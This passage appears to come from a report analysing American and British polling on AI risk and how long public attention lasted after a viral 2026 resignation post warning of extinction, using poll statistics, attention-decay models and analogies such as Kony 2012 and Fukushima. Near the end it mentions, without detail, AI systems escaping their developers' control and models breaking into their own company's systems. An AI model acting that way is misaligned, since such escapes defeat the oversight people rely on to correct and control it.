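Worry can also fall. Gallup and Bentley University found that 40 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, but only 31 per cent did in 2025. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the figure was back to nearly 40 per cent in 2026, before Coxon posted. Comparing only the last two years would therefore show a sharp rise, even though the figure was no higher than in 2023.

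Concern about extinction has moved similarly. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* then found that, between 2023 and September 2026, concern had risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Between the two polls, President Trump returned to office, sided with the companies that want to build quickly and called the warnings a hoax. Voters' opinions of him may have shaped their opinions of AI.

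The belief that AI might threaten humanity was also common in Britain before the summer. In December 2025 YouGov found that 75 per cent of 1,287 British adults were concerned that it could eventually do so. A year before the post, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe. The Institute campaigns for this, so it had a motive to choose favourable wording, but neutral pollsters later found similar results.

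### The same questions before and after

Polls can show a change in opinion only by repeating a question, and the change reveals little about one week in September unless the readings are close together. Besides Reuters/Ipsos, the other recent comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and asked again in September.

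| Question | Earlier readings | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |
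| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021; 52% in June 2026 | No reading |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31% in 2025; nearly 40% in 2026 | No reading |

Nobody seems to have published an October or November repeat of any of these questions. Two October polls asked different questions, so their results can't be used to extend the earlier series. AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

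### Whether three points is a real rise

Only the Reuters/Ipsos figure in the table has a reading from the month before the post. Its rise of three points is small enough to be chance, because pollsters question only a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. If a share p of n people give some answer, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). In about 95 samples out of 100, the result will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

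A change between two polls is less certain than either poll alone, because both contain errors. Assume that Ipsos also questioned about 1,277 people in August. The 95 per cent margin on the difference is then

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion had not moved, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12 per cent of the time. The real margin is probably wider, since pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which usually adds some error. The figures of 36 and 39 could also have been as little as two points apart before rounding.

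Larger samples would have helped. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 4,446 people in August 2025, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. If both polls being compared had samples that large, the margin of error on the difference would be about two points, so a three-point rise would be fairly clear.

Reuters also noted that 39 per cent was the highest figure since it began asking in March. If it asked every month, there have been seven readings, and without a trend the latest would be the highest by chance about one time in seven.

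Quinnipiac's figure fell by two points. If its September sample was about as large as its March one, the margin of error on that change is about 4.7 points, so the true change is probably between a fall of almost seven points and a rise of almost three. This poll is therefore evidence against a big jump in how much harm Americans expect AI to do in their day-to-day lives, though they could still have become more afraid of extinction.

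A change larger than the margin of error can still mean little. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 26 per cent of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society in January, and 31 per cent did around the start of April. With about 1,100 people in each poll, the margin of error is 3.7 points, so by the usual test Americans had become more optimistic about AI that winter. But no famous post explains the rise, and most other surveys suggested the opposite.

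### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters can get almost any level of fear about extinction by changing the question.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| At least a significant risk | Politico, September | 37% |
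| A "high risk" of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 33% |
| Almost certain | Politico, September | 17% |

A question about concern gets the highest figure because the answers reflect both how likely people think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can sensibly be very concerned, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. That person would be among Quinnipiac's 73 per cent but not among the 33 per cent who told ABC and the Post that the risk was high.

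Politico's figure of 63 per cent depends on which answers are counted. The largest group of respondents chose "moderate", the middle of five answers, which people with no firm opinion often choose. Without them the figure is 37 per cent. Politico's summary, as quoted by Common Dreams, was that 63 per cent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". By that description, the 15 per cent who saw a very small risk should also count, which would raise the total to 78 per cent.

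In April 2023, the same month YouGov found 46 per cent concerned about the end of the human race, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults about similar subjects in different words. It estimated that 9 per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. It also estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all in everyday life about AI. These answers don't contradict YouGov's, because people can be concerned about the end of the human race when a pollster raises it and not think about it otherwise.

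Naming the danger may matter as well. In early 2026 YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were, including 46 per cent of Democrats. AI is a technology, so this question covers everything the AI question does and more. Yet by September 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about AI alone. Either liberals became far more worried within about six months, or the word "AI" calls up a danger that "technology" doesn't. (Liberals and Democrats are also not quite the same people.)

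The option to have no opinion affects the results as much as any of this. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of respondents were unsure or gave no answer about AI's effect on society, while 39 per cent were negative and 11 per cent positive. In the ABC poll, which Ipsos also ran a few weeks later, almost everyone chose a side, with 57 per cent saying bad and 42 per cent good. Both shares were higher mostly because more people answered, so the difference between the polls is not good evidence that hostility to AI jumped in those weeks.

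The answers a poll offers also affect what people seem to want done. Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News likewise found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most think America needs it to compete. Many of Politico's 48 per cent probably wanted a slower pace and chose the pause because it was the closest option.

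### Why no poll isolates the post

Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out on 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread and one day before Politico's poll began. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also backed the idea of slowing down by the time that poll began. Before Reuters and Ipsos finished their poll, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had appeared together at a Washington forum on controlling AI. Respondents who had grown more worried since August might have been influenced by any of these people, or by the summer's incidents.

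In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 69 per cent of respondents had been following reports that the big AI companies wanted to slow down. This is good evidence that the September attention reached well beyond X, but those reports were mainly about the chief executives.

On 10 September, before the essay appeared, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. A one-day poll can't show a change without an earlier poll that used the same wording. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after that week's warnings, claims a rise in worry, but that rise may have begun months before the warnings.

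Separating the effect of Coxon's post from that of Amodei's essay would have required a poll that asked the same question every day from late August. A jump in concern on 9 September would have pointed to the post, and a jump on 13 September to the essay.

### AI's rank among voters' issues

Fear of extinction is barely related to how people rank AI as a political issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

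A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not rank it highly. About 2 per cent thought so and did rank it highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Voters who expected extinction were therefore barely more inclined to rank AI highly than voters in general.

According to Jain's headline, these voters don't care, but they may instead think the danger is decades away, or that no politician can do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *The Terminator* in an Associated Press interview but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Some respondents may also have said "likely" without meaning it, since the answer commits them to nothing.

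Other polls suggest that extinction isn't the leading worry about AI. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share for extinction. Pew found in June that 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years. So if AI becomes a higher priority for voters, the reason may be wages or electricity bills.

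In AP-NORC's October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This doesn't establish that AI is a high priority for them, because people can call any number of things very important, whereas a ranking makes them choose. AP-NORC also found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which makes it a hard issue to vote on.

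The ranking dates from three months before the post, and none of the September polls seems to have repeated it, so AI may have risen since then.

### Two readings of the same polls

One interpretation is that the events of September changed public opinion. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose, and a YouGov poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Liberals' fear of extinction rose by 19 points in three years. A real jump could also easily have gone unmeasured, because pollsters hadn't asked about extinction in the right way just beforehand.

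On the other reading, the polls recorded a worry that was already there. Pew's figure has been about 52 per cent since 2023, and Quinnipiac's was slightly lower after the post than in March. Even the 63 per cent is close to an earlier result: in May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. YouGov was also reporting rising pessimism about AI's effect on society by June 2025, so the rising concern reported in September was not new.

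The second reading better fits the polling on general unease about AI. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise came between April 2025 and March 2026, before either the incidents or the post, and the figure was no higher in September. For concern about extinction, there is too little evidence to choose between the readings, because the only repeated question was asked in 2023 and again in 2026.

Both could also be partly right if Democrats became more afraid while Republicans became less afraid after Trump dismissed the warnings, leaving the national average steady. The gap between the parties varies a good deal from poll to poll. In the October ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 per cent of each group thought extinction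 almost certain.

### What re-interviewing the same people would show

Ordinary polls question new people each time, so they measure only the net change. A panel study questions the same people again, so it also shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Suppose the 1,277 Reuters/Ipsos respondents from September had all answered in August too. The negative share could have risen by three points because 5 per cent turned against AI and 2 per cent turned the other way, or because 13 per cent turned against it and 10 per cent turned the other way. The first case would be a small, settled shift. In the second, nearly a quarter of people would have changed their answer within weeks, which would suggest that many had no firm opinion.

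A panel is also more precise because it interviews the same people each time, so differences between two samples don't add error. If a share a moved towards the negative answer and a share b moved away from it, the 95 per cent margin on the change is 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) ÷ n). The margin is about 1.4 points in the first case and 2.6 in the second, so in both cases the three-point rise would be too big to attribute to sampling error.

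Researchers could then ask everyone whether they had seen Coxon's post, and compare people who had given the same answers in August. If those who saw it became more worried than those who didn't, the post would be a plausible cause but not a proven one, because people who use X or follow AI news differ from others in ways their August answers may not capture. The August interview might itself make people notice stories about AI, so the researchers would also need a separate group interviewed only in September.

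Two organisations have already done the summer part of this work. Pew's June respondents all belong to its standing panel, so Pew can ask them the same question again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and to about as many in June and July. It also uses a standing panel, so it could go back to its summer respondents.

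## How long sudden attention lasts

Many people who study public attention would expect the alarm of September 2026 to fade within weeks, as most alarms do. Others think each surge leaves attention or concern somewhat higher than before, so the next one starts from a higher level. Both can be right about the same event. If daily searches for a subject rise from 100 to 10,000 and then fall to 200, they are down 98 per cent from their peak but still double their original level. People who say a surge has faded are usually comparing attention with its peak, but whether the surge had a lasting effect depends on how attention compares with its level beforehand.

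Commentators were already disagreeing in September about how long the attention would last. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi wrote that the surge showed "no signs of stopping". A New York Times essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays in Romanian, called Coxon the latest in a series of messengers of doom, perhaps beginning with the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. On this view, he set off one panic among many, and another will presumably replace it.

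### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known theory of fading comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who wondered how long Americans would stay interested in pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic problems follows a regular cycle of excitement and boredom more closely than it follows the problems themselves. The cycle has five stages:

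1. The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. An event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject because it frightens them, and the rest get bored. By then some other problem has usually reached the second stage.
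5. The problem enters a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

AI safety fits the first stage well, since specialists worried about it for years while few other people did. September looks like the second stage. The third would begin when people realised that slowing AI down might mean worse products, lower share prices and a smaller lead over China.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the whole cycle if most people don't suffer from it much, if the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Extinction from AI meets the first two conditions, because nobody has suffered from it yet and many people use the technology or own a share of it. It partly meets the third, because the prospect is exciting but reporters can't film it, and after a few weeks they may have nothing new to say.

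Downs's theory is the standard account of how public attention fades, but it still predicts that attention settles somewhat above where it started. He expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one nobody had discovered, and he thought agencies and programmes that began during the excitement would usually survive it.

### Bursts that change institutions

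In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years because a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls it and agrees on how to describe it. When outsiders get the public to see the subject differently, other committees, courts and state governments take it up, and each new participant attracts more. The old arrangement can collapse within a few years, and the new rules stay after attention moves on. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory of evolution in which species change little for long periods and then change fast.

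Their main example was nuclear power. A burst of enthusiasm after the Second World War led the United States to create an Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, and a congressional committee that supported it. Critics later took their case to the courts, the states and other committees. Their pressure led Congress to break up the commission in 1974 and abolish the committee in 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

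Downs's own example also fits this theory. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in October 1972, a few months after he predicted that interest in the environment would decline. Interest did decline, but both laws are still in force. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described a similar cycle in press coverage: a scare, then a backlash in which reporters find a few doubters, then silence. But she had seen this cycle happen twice with the environment, and the first one lasted almost a decade after Earth Day in 1970.

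A surge can also have a lasting effect on what people know about each other's views. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people often hide an unpopular opinion until they see how many others share it, and then many speak up at once. This is the preference cascade in thezvi's title. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic to millions of people finding out that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. People can discover that only once, so it soon stops being news, but they don't forget it. Someone who kept quiet about AI in August for fear of sounding mad may now feel able to speak.

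### How fast attention decays

Physicists have measured the fading itself. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, followed the views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos for eight months. About 90 per cent of the videos had little activity or varied at random. The other 500,000 or so had a burst of views, after which the daily number fell along a power law:

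A(t) ∝ 1 ÷ t^p

Here A(t) is the number of views on day t, counting the peak as day 1, and a larger p means faster fading. Under a power law, views fall by the same proportion every time t doubles. If p is 0.6, day 2 gets about two-thirds as many views as day 1, and day 4 gets about two-thirds as many as day 2. Views fall quickly at first and then very slowly, which is why an old video can keep getting a few views for years.

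In their explanation, people don't watch a video as soon as they hear of it. The chance that someone watches it t days later falls as 1 ÷ t^(1+θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. Each viewer brings in an average of R further viewers, with R defined as in the cascade formula. If an outside event such as a news report causes the burst and R is well below 1, sharing soon dies out. Only the delays of people who heard of the video through the event then matter, so p is 1 + θ. If an outside event causes the burst but R is close to 1, late viewers keep bringing in later ones, so p drops to 1 − θ and views decline more slowly. If the burst grew by word of mouth instead, p is 1 − 2θ, and views climb before the peak about as gradually as they fall after it.

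The researchers sorted the videos into three groups by the share of total views that came on the busiest day. They called the groups junk, quality and viral, and the most common values of p were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. These values match the theory if θ is 0.4. The table converts each p into daily views as a share of day 1.

| What caused the burst | p | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
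| Outside event, little sharing afterwards | 1.4 | 4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Outside event, heavy sharing afterwards | 0.6 | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Word of mouth | 0.2 | 63% | 51% | 41% |
| Intense news coverage (tsunami donations) | 2.5 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.001% |

The last row comes from *New Power Law Signature of Media Exposure in Human Response Waiting Time* (2009), which found that donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 fell as a power law with an exponent of about 2.5. Its explanation is that saturation coverage makes people act at once instead of putting the task off, so few are left to act later. A check on YouTube videos with sudden bursts of views gave this explanation only preliminary support.

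The exponents are less clear-cut than the table suggests. *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009) argues that the three groups of videos overlap a good deal, so the speed at which a video fades doesn't reliably show what caused its burst. The exponent also varies between similar events. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found an exponent of 0.58 when they counted downloads of their own papers after a newspaper printed the web address. In a later test, Johansen found an exponent of about 1.

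Attention on Twitter was already short-lived and getting shorter before the company became X. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2011) found that outside events caused most peaks in hashtag use and that spreading from user to user played a minor part. In 2019 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported that a hashtag stayed in the daily top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The peaks stayed roughly as high, but hashtags rose and fell more steeply. The researchers found similar acceleration in cinema ticket sales and Google searches, though not in Wikipedia traffic. They attributed it to a growing amount of material competing for limited attention.

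### How fast Coxon's post faded

Coxon's post had about 115 million views after roughly a day, 165 million by 11 September and about 170 million by 24 September. So 68 per cent of the views counted by 24 September came in roughly the first day, and 97 per cent came within about three days. Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* reports about 171 million views in less than a week, which would mean the post had almost stopped gaining views by then.

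The post got 68 per cent of its views on its busiest day. Crane and Sornette's sorting rule puts it in the middle group, where an outside event is followed by heavy sharing and views fade slowly. On day 10 it should have had a quarter of its first-day views, which would be nearly 30 million, but it had far fewer.

No single exponent fits the decline in the post's views. The post gained about 50 million views over its second and third days, which fits an exponent of about 1.8. With that exponent, it would have gained a further 28 million between 13 and 24 September, but it gained only 1 or 2 million. The inputs are rounded, and the exact hour of the 11 September figure is unknown, but no reasonable adjustment would explain a gap that large. The feed's limit of about 48 hours most likely cut the views off. YouTube, by contrast, keeps recommending old videos, and people also find them by searching.

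This makes the view count a poor guide to how long people stayed interested. They may have stopped seeing the post because X stopped showing it, but kept reading about the subject elsewhere. On 14 September, when the post was gaining almost no new views, Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) still described "massive media coverage".

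### What kept AI in the news until December

Nobody seems to have published a week-by-week count of searches or news stories for October and November. The Google figures compare September with August, so they can't show when interest peaked or how fast it fell. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* also reports that searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026 per cent in a month, and those for water purification tablets and making stone tools by more than 500 per cent. The analysis came from Nibble, a learning app that benefits when people want to learn things. Its own historian suggested that the searches might reflect a longing for simpler times as much as fear of AI.

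The subject had plenty of chances to return to the news:

- In October, there was a run of serious security failures, including a flaw in PHP, the software behind much of the web, that leaked a day before the fix was ready. thezvi, in *AI #191*, thought that day was probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity so far.
- On 5 November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.
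- On 13 November, Coxon posted about a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors and called it a big factor in his resignation.
- On 19 November, Anthropic's shares began trading, and protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on models that can build their own successors, The Standard reported.
- In late November, the Guardian reported fears that AI might soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments. Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on 2 December, and America's National Security Agency issued a warning about information security soon afterwards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*.

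These events kept AI in the news, but several were about hacking and codes rather than extinction. Someone could follow them all and still think less about Coxon's warning with each one.

METR's report was arguably better evidence for his warning than his own thread. He had said the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic measuring its progress towards that. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders couldn't check the result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the report came out while the midterm elections dominated the news. Downs would have recognised both the competition from other news and the gap between how much was happening and how much people noticed.

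While the subject lost much of its public audience, specialists grew more alarmed. Mother Jones describes AI safety researchers going from quite worried to totally alarmed, and then, within weeks, to something close to panic about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the first people to share Coxon's thread, now expected an explosion in AI's abilities in 2027 and wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

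Coxon's own audience had shrunk enormously. His post of 13 November passed a million views, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). That was about as many as Mrinank Sharma's resignation post had drawn in February, but under 1 per cent of the roughly 170 million for Coxon's own resignation post. The comparison with his resignation is slightly unfair, since the November post showed a chart with no numbers on its vertical axis, which is unlikely to excite many readers. His audience was still far larger than in August, when hardly anyone would have seen a post by him on any subject.

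The best sign of a change among the general public was AI's growing importance to voters. The Democratic data analyst David Shor reported in September that it had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to thezvi. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. No later reading seems to be available, so the rise could have been temporary.

### Earlier surges of worry about AI

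The first big surge in attention came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers around the world covered the statement, whose more than 350 initial signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

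The third surge is the closest parallel to Coxon's. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur and investor, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He asked readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic, and argued that AI was about to disrupt other people's work as it had disrupted his own. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, says the essay received well over 100 million views. He is hostile to the essay, which he says a chatbot wrote, so he had no reason to exaggerate its success.

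If that figure is right, a post about AI reached 100 million views before the summer's incidents, before that spring's new ranking models on X, and without anybody resigning. That would mean none of these was necessary for a post about AI to become that popular, though they may have been for one about extinction.

| Surge | Height | What happened next | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 signatures | No pause; fear of AI ending the human race fell from 46% to 36% by late 2024 | Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which began that spring |
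| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 signatories at launch; worldwide coverage | Interest moved to AI's everyday uses | Company heads on record about extinction |
| Shumer's essay, February 2026 | Well over 100 million views | No published figures | Unknown |
| Coxon's post, September 2026 | About 170 million views | 97% of views came in about three days | AI ranked higher with voters, at least in September |

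On 24 March, six weeks after Shumer's essay, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) observed that people had "moved on" from the warnings of 2023 to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Shumer's essay had over 100 million views, but it was mostly about jobs, which partly explains why the Canadian centre could publish that headline so soon afterwards. The headline also suggests that the essay hadn't revived the worries of 2023.

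The surges of 2023 did leave a public record that Coxon could use. To argue that talk of doom wasn't an exaggeration, he pointed out that senior people in the industry had already gone on record about extinction, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The clearest example is the statement of May 2023, which reporters could still look up even though it had been out of the news for years.

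General unease about AI, which probably owed more to ChatGPT than to the open letter, held steady after 2023 while fear of extinction fell.

### Kony 2012

On 5 March 2012 the American charity Invisible Children released *Kony 2012*, a half-hour film about Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army had abducted thousands of children in central Africa. The film reached 100 million views within six days, faster than any earlier online video, according to the analytics company Visible Measures. Pew found that 58 per cent of Americans under 30 had heard of it within days.

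Invisible Children asked supporters to cover their cities with posters on the night of 20 April, but in many places very few turned up. At the end of 2014, the charity announced that it would close most of its operations. Before the film came out, the United States had sent about a hundred military advisers to help find Kony, and it ended the mission in 2017 without catching him. More than a decade after its release, the film still has only a little over 100 million views on YouTube.

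Coxon's case resembles this one in some uncomfortable ways. Invisible Children had also lined up its early sharers, mainly church and student groups it had been visiting for years, and the film asked viewers to send it to a list of celebrities. Both campaigns also depended heavily on one man. Ten days after the release, the film's director had a public breakdown, and much of the coverage turned to him. In November, coverage of Coxon turned to whether he would give up his OpenAI shares, and he told his Stanford audience that he might even go back to an AI company, NDTV reported. (He told AFP ten days later that he planned to work for a non-profit.)

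The comparison fails on how closely each issue touches people's own lives. Nearly everyone who watched the film lived thousands of miles from Kony and had no further reason to think about him once it ended, and its call to action was for one particular night. People encounter AI on their phones and in their offices, and AI companies put out something newsworthy almost every week.

### Black Lives Matter after May 2020

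George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May 2020 led to some of the largest protests in American history. The New York Times reported, using polling by Civiqs, that support for the Black Lives Matter movement then rose about as much in two weeks as it had in the previous two years. Shor's claim about AI in September 2026 is worded almost identically.

Pew found that 67 per cent of American adults supported Black Lives Matter in June 2020, 55 per cent in September and 51 per cent in 2023. Most of the decline came in the first three months. Support in 2023 was still above the 43 per cent Pew found in 2016, though Pew ran that survey differently and support had been growing before George Floyd's death.

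Support for Black Lives Matter fell from 60 to 45 per cent among white adults between June and September 2020, but stayed in the high eighties among Black adults. Within a year of George Floyd's murder, white Americans and Republicans in the Civiqs data were less supportive than they had been before it.

Concern about AI could follow this course, since liberals and conservatives have already moved apart on the risk of extinction. But politicians of both parties took up Coxon's concerns, whereas by 2020 the parties had disagreed about the movement for years. Public support for AI safety also hasn't faced a test comparable to the summer of 2020, when millions of people marched and gave both supporters and opponents something to react to.

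### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station to melt down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. A WIN-Gallup International survey soon afterwards found that support for nuclear power in Japan had dropped from 62 to 39 per cent. The 62 per cent figure relies on people's memories of their views before the accident, so the true fall may have been different.

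The shift in Japanese opinion then lasted for over a decade. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun regularly polled people on whether idle reactors should restart, and supporters didn't reach a majority until February 2023, when they led by 51 to 42 per cent. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported fuel expensive.

The accident barely changed American opinion of nuclear power. Gallup found 57 per cent in favour a few days before it and the same share a year later. Support then fell to 44 per cent by 2016, when cheap gas had made reactors seem unnecessary. Germany, which had no meltdown either, had a large anti-nuclear movement, a strong Green party and a recent quarrel over how long to keep its reactors running. Within months of the accident, its parliament voted to close them all, and the last three shut in 2023.

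This case has the subject most like AI, a technology that few people understand and that experts disagree about, but its events were the least similar. Japan lost towns and, for a time, nearly all its reactors, whereas the Hugging Face attack did most people no harm. A warning of a disaster should probably change opinion less, and for a shorter time, than an actual disaster.

### What separates lasting from passing attention

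The clearest difference between the cases is personal experience. Fukushima changed opinion for longest in the country where it happened, and support for Black Lives Matter held up best among the people most exposed to the harm. For AI, this suggests that worries about jobs, electricity bills and chatbots will last longer than worry about extinction, a risk people have to take on trust because nobody can have experienced it. About half of American adults had used a chatbot by early 2026, up by nearly half since 2024, according to Pew figures in the Hindustan Times.

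Other people's reactions also matter, and they can be discouraging. The same paper reports that Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, and others thought she was "the weird friend". A person in that position needs several more friends to agree, or a new event to point to, before raising the subject again.

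New events kept the environment in the news through the 1970s, including the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, while the film Kony 2012 had no widely noticed sequel. Public attention to AI safety should last if AI systems keep escaping their developers' control. But repeated events may also become routine. The fourth disclosure of a break-in by a company's own models is less shocking than the first, and if none of the break-ins does visible harm, people may reasonably conclude that these incidents are survivable.

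Organisations determine whether anyone uses the attention while it lasts. Activity by American federal agencies in a given field has usually peaked when public concern was highest or just after, so campaigners have only a short time to get action started. The AI safety movement already had lobbyists, researchers and donors well before September, which makes it more like Germany's anti-nuclear movement than like Invisible Children with its single film. But it has few ordinary members, and the industry's organisations have more money.

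Partisan sorting is the hardest condition to judge, because it can make concern last but also stop it spreading. Once a worry becomes part of a party's identity, that party's supporters stay worried between crises, as Democrats have about climate change, while the other party's supporters resist the worry for the same reason. If concern about AI becomes partisan, a poll of all Americans might show the September surge vanishing even though one half of the country remained much more worried than before.

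## Whether attention became action

Coxon appealed directly only to researchers at the AI companies, so his post gave most readers no specific action to take. Some acted anyway, but it is hard to say how much of what they, the companies and the politicians did was because of the post. Some of these people and organisations cited it, so the link is documented. Others acted after it appeared without giving it as a reason, which makes a link plausible, and others had already started before it appeared, so it can't have prompted them.

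### Volunteers

The clearest response came at PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then rose nearly sevenfold to 681 in the week of Coxon's post, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which appears to be a copy of a newspaper feature. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down came out only on the Saturday of that week, so it can't explain much of the jump.

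At least one recruit to another group gave the post as a reason for joining. Emma, a 28-year-old London bartender, joined Pull the Plug, a group of about 300 members that favours direct action, after the Hugging Face attack and then Coxon's resignation alarmed her. She helped disrupt an industry dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking.

The 681 volunteers amount to about one for every 1,160 people who liked the first post. Signing up takes little effort, and many of them may have done nothing more. Before the surge, the British branch reported in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. For a group that small, even 50 recruits who stayed would be a big gain.

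No comparable weekly figures seem to be public for ControlAI or Encode AI, or for donations to any of these groups.

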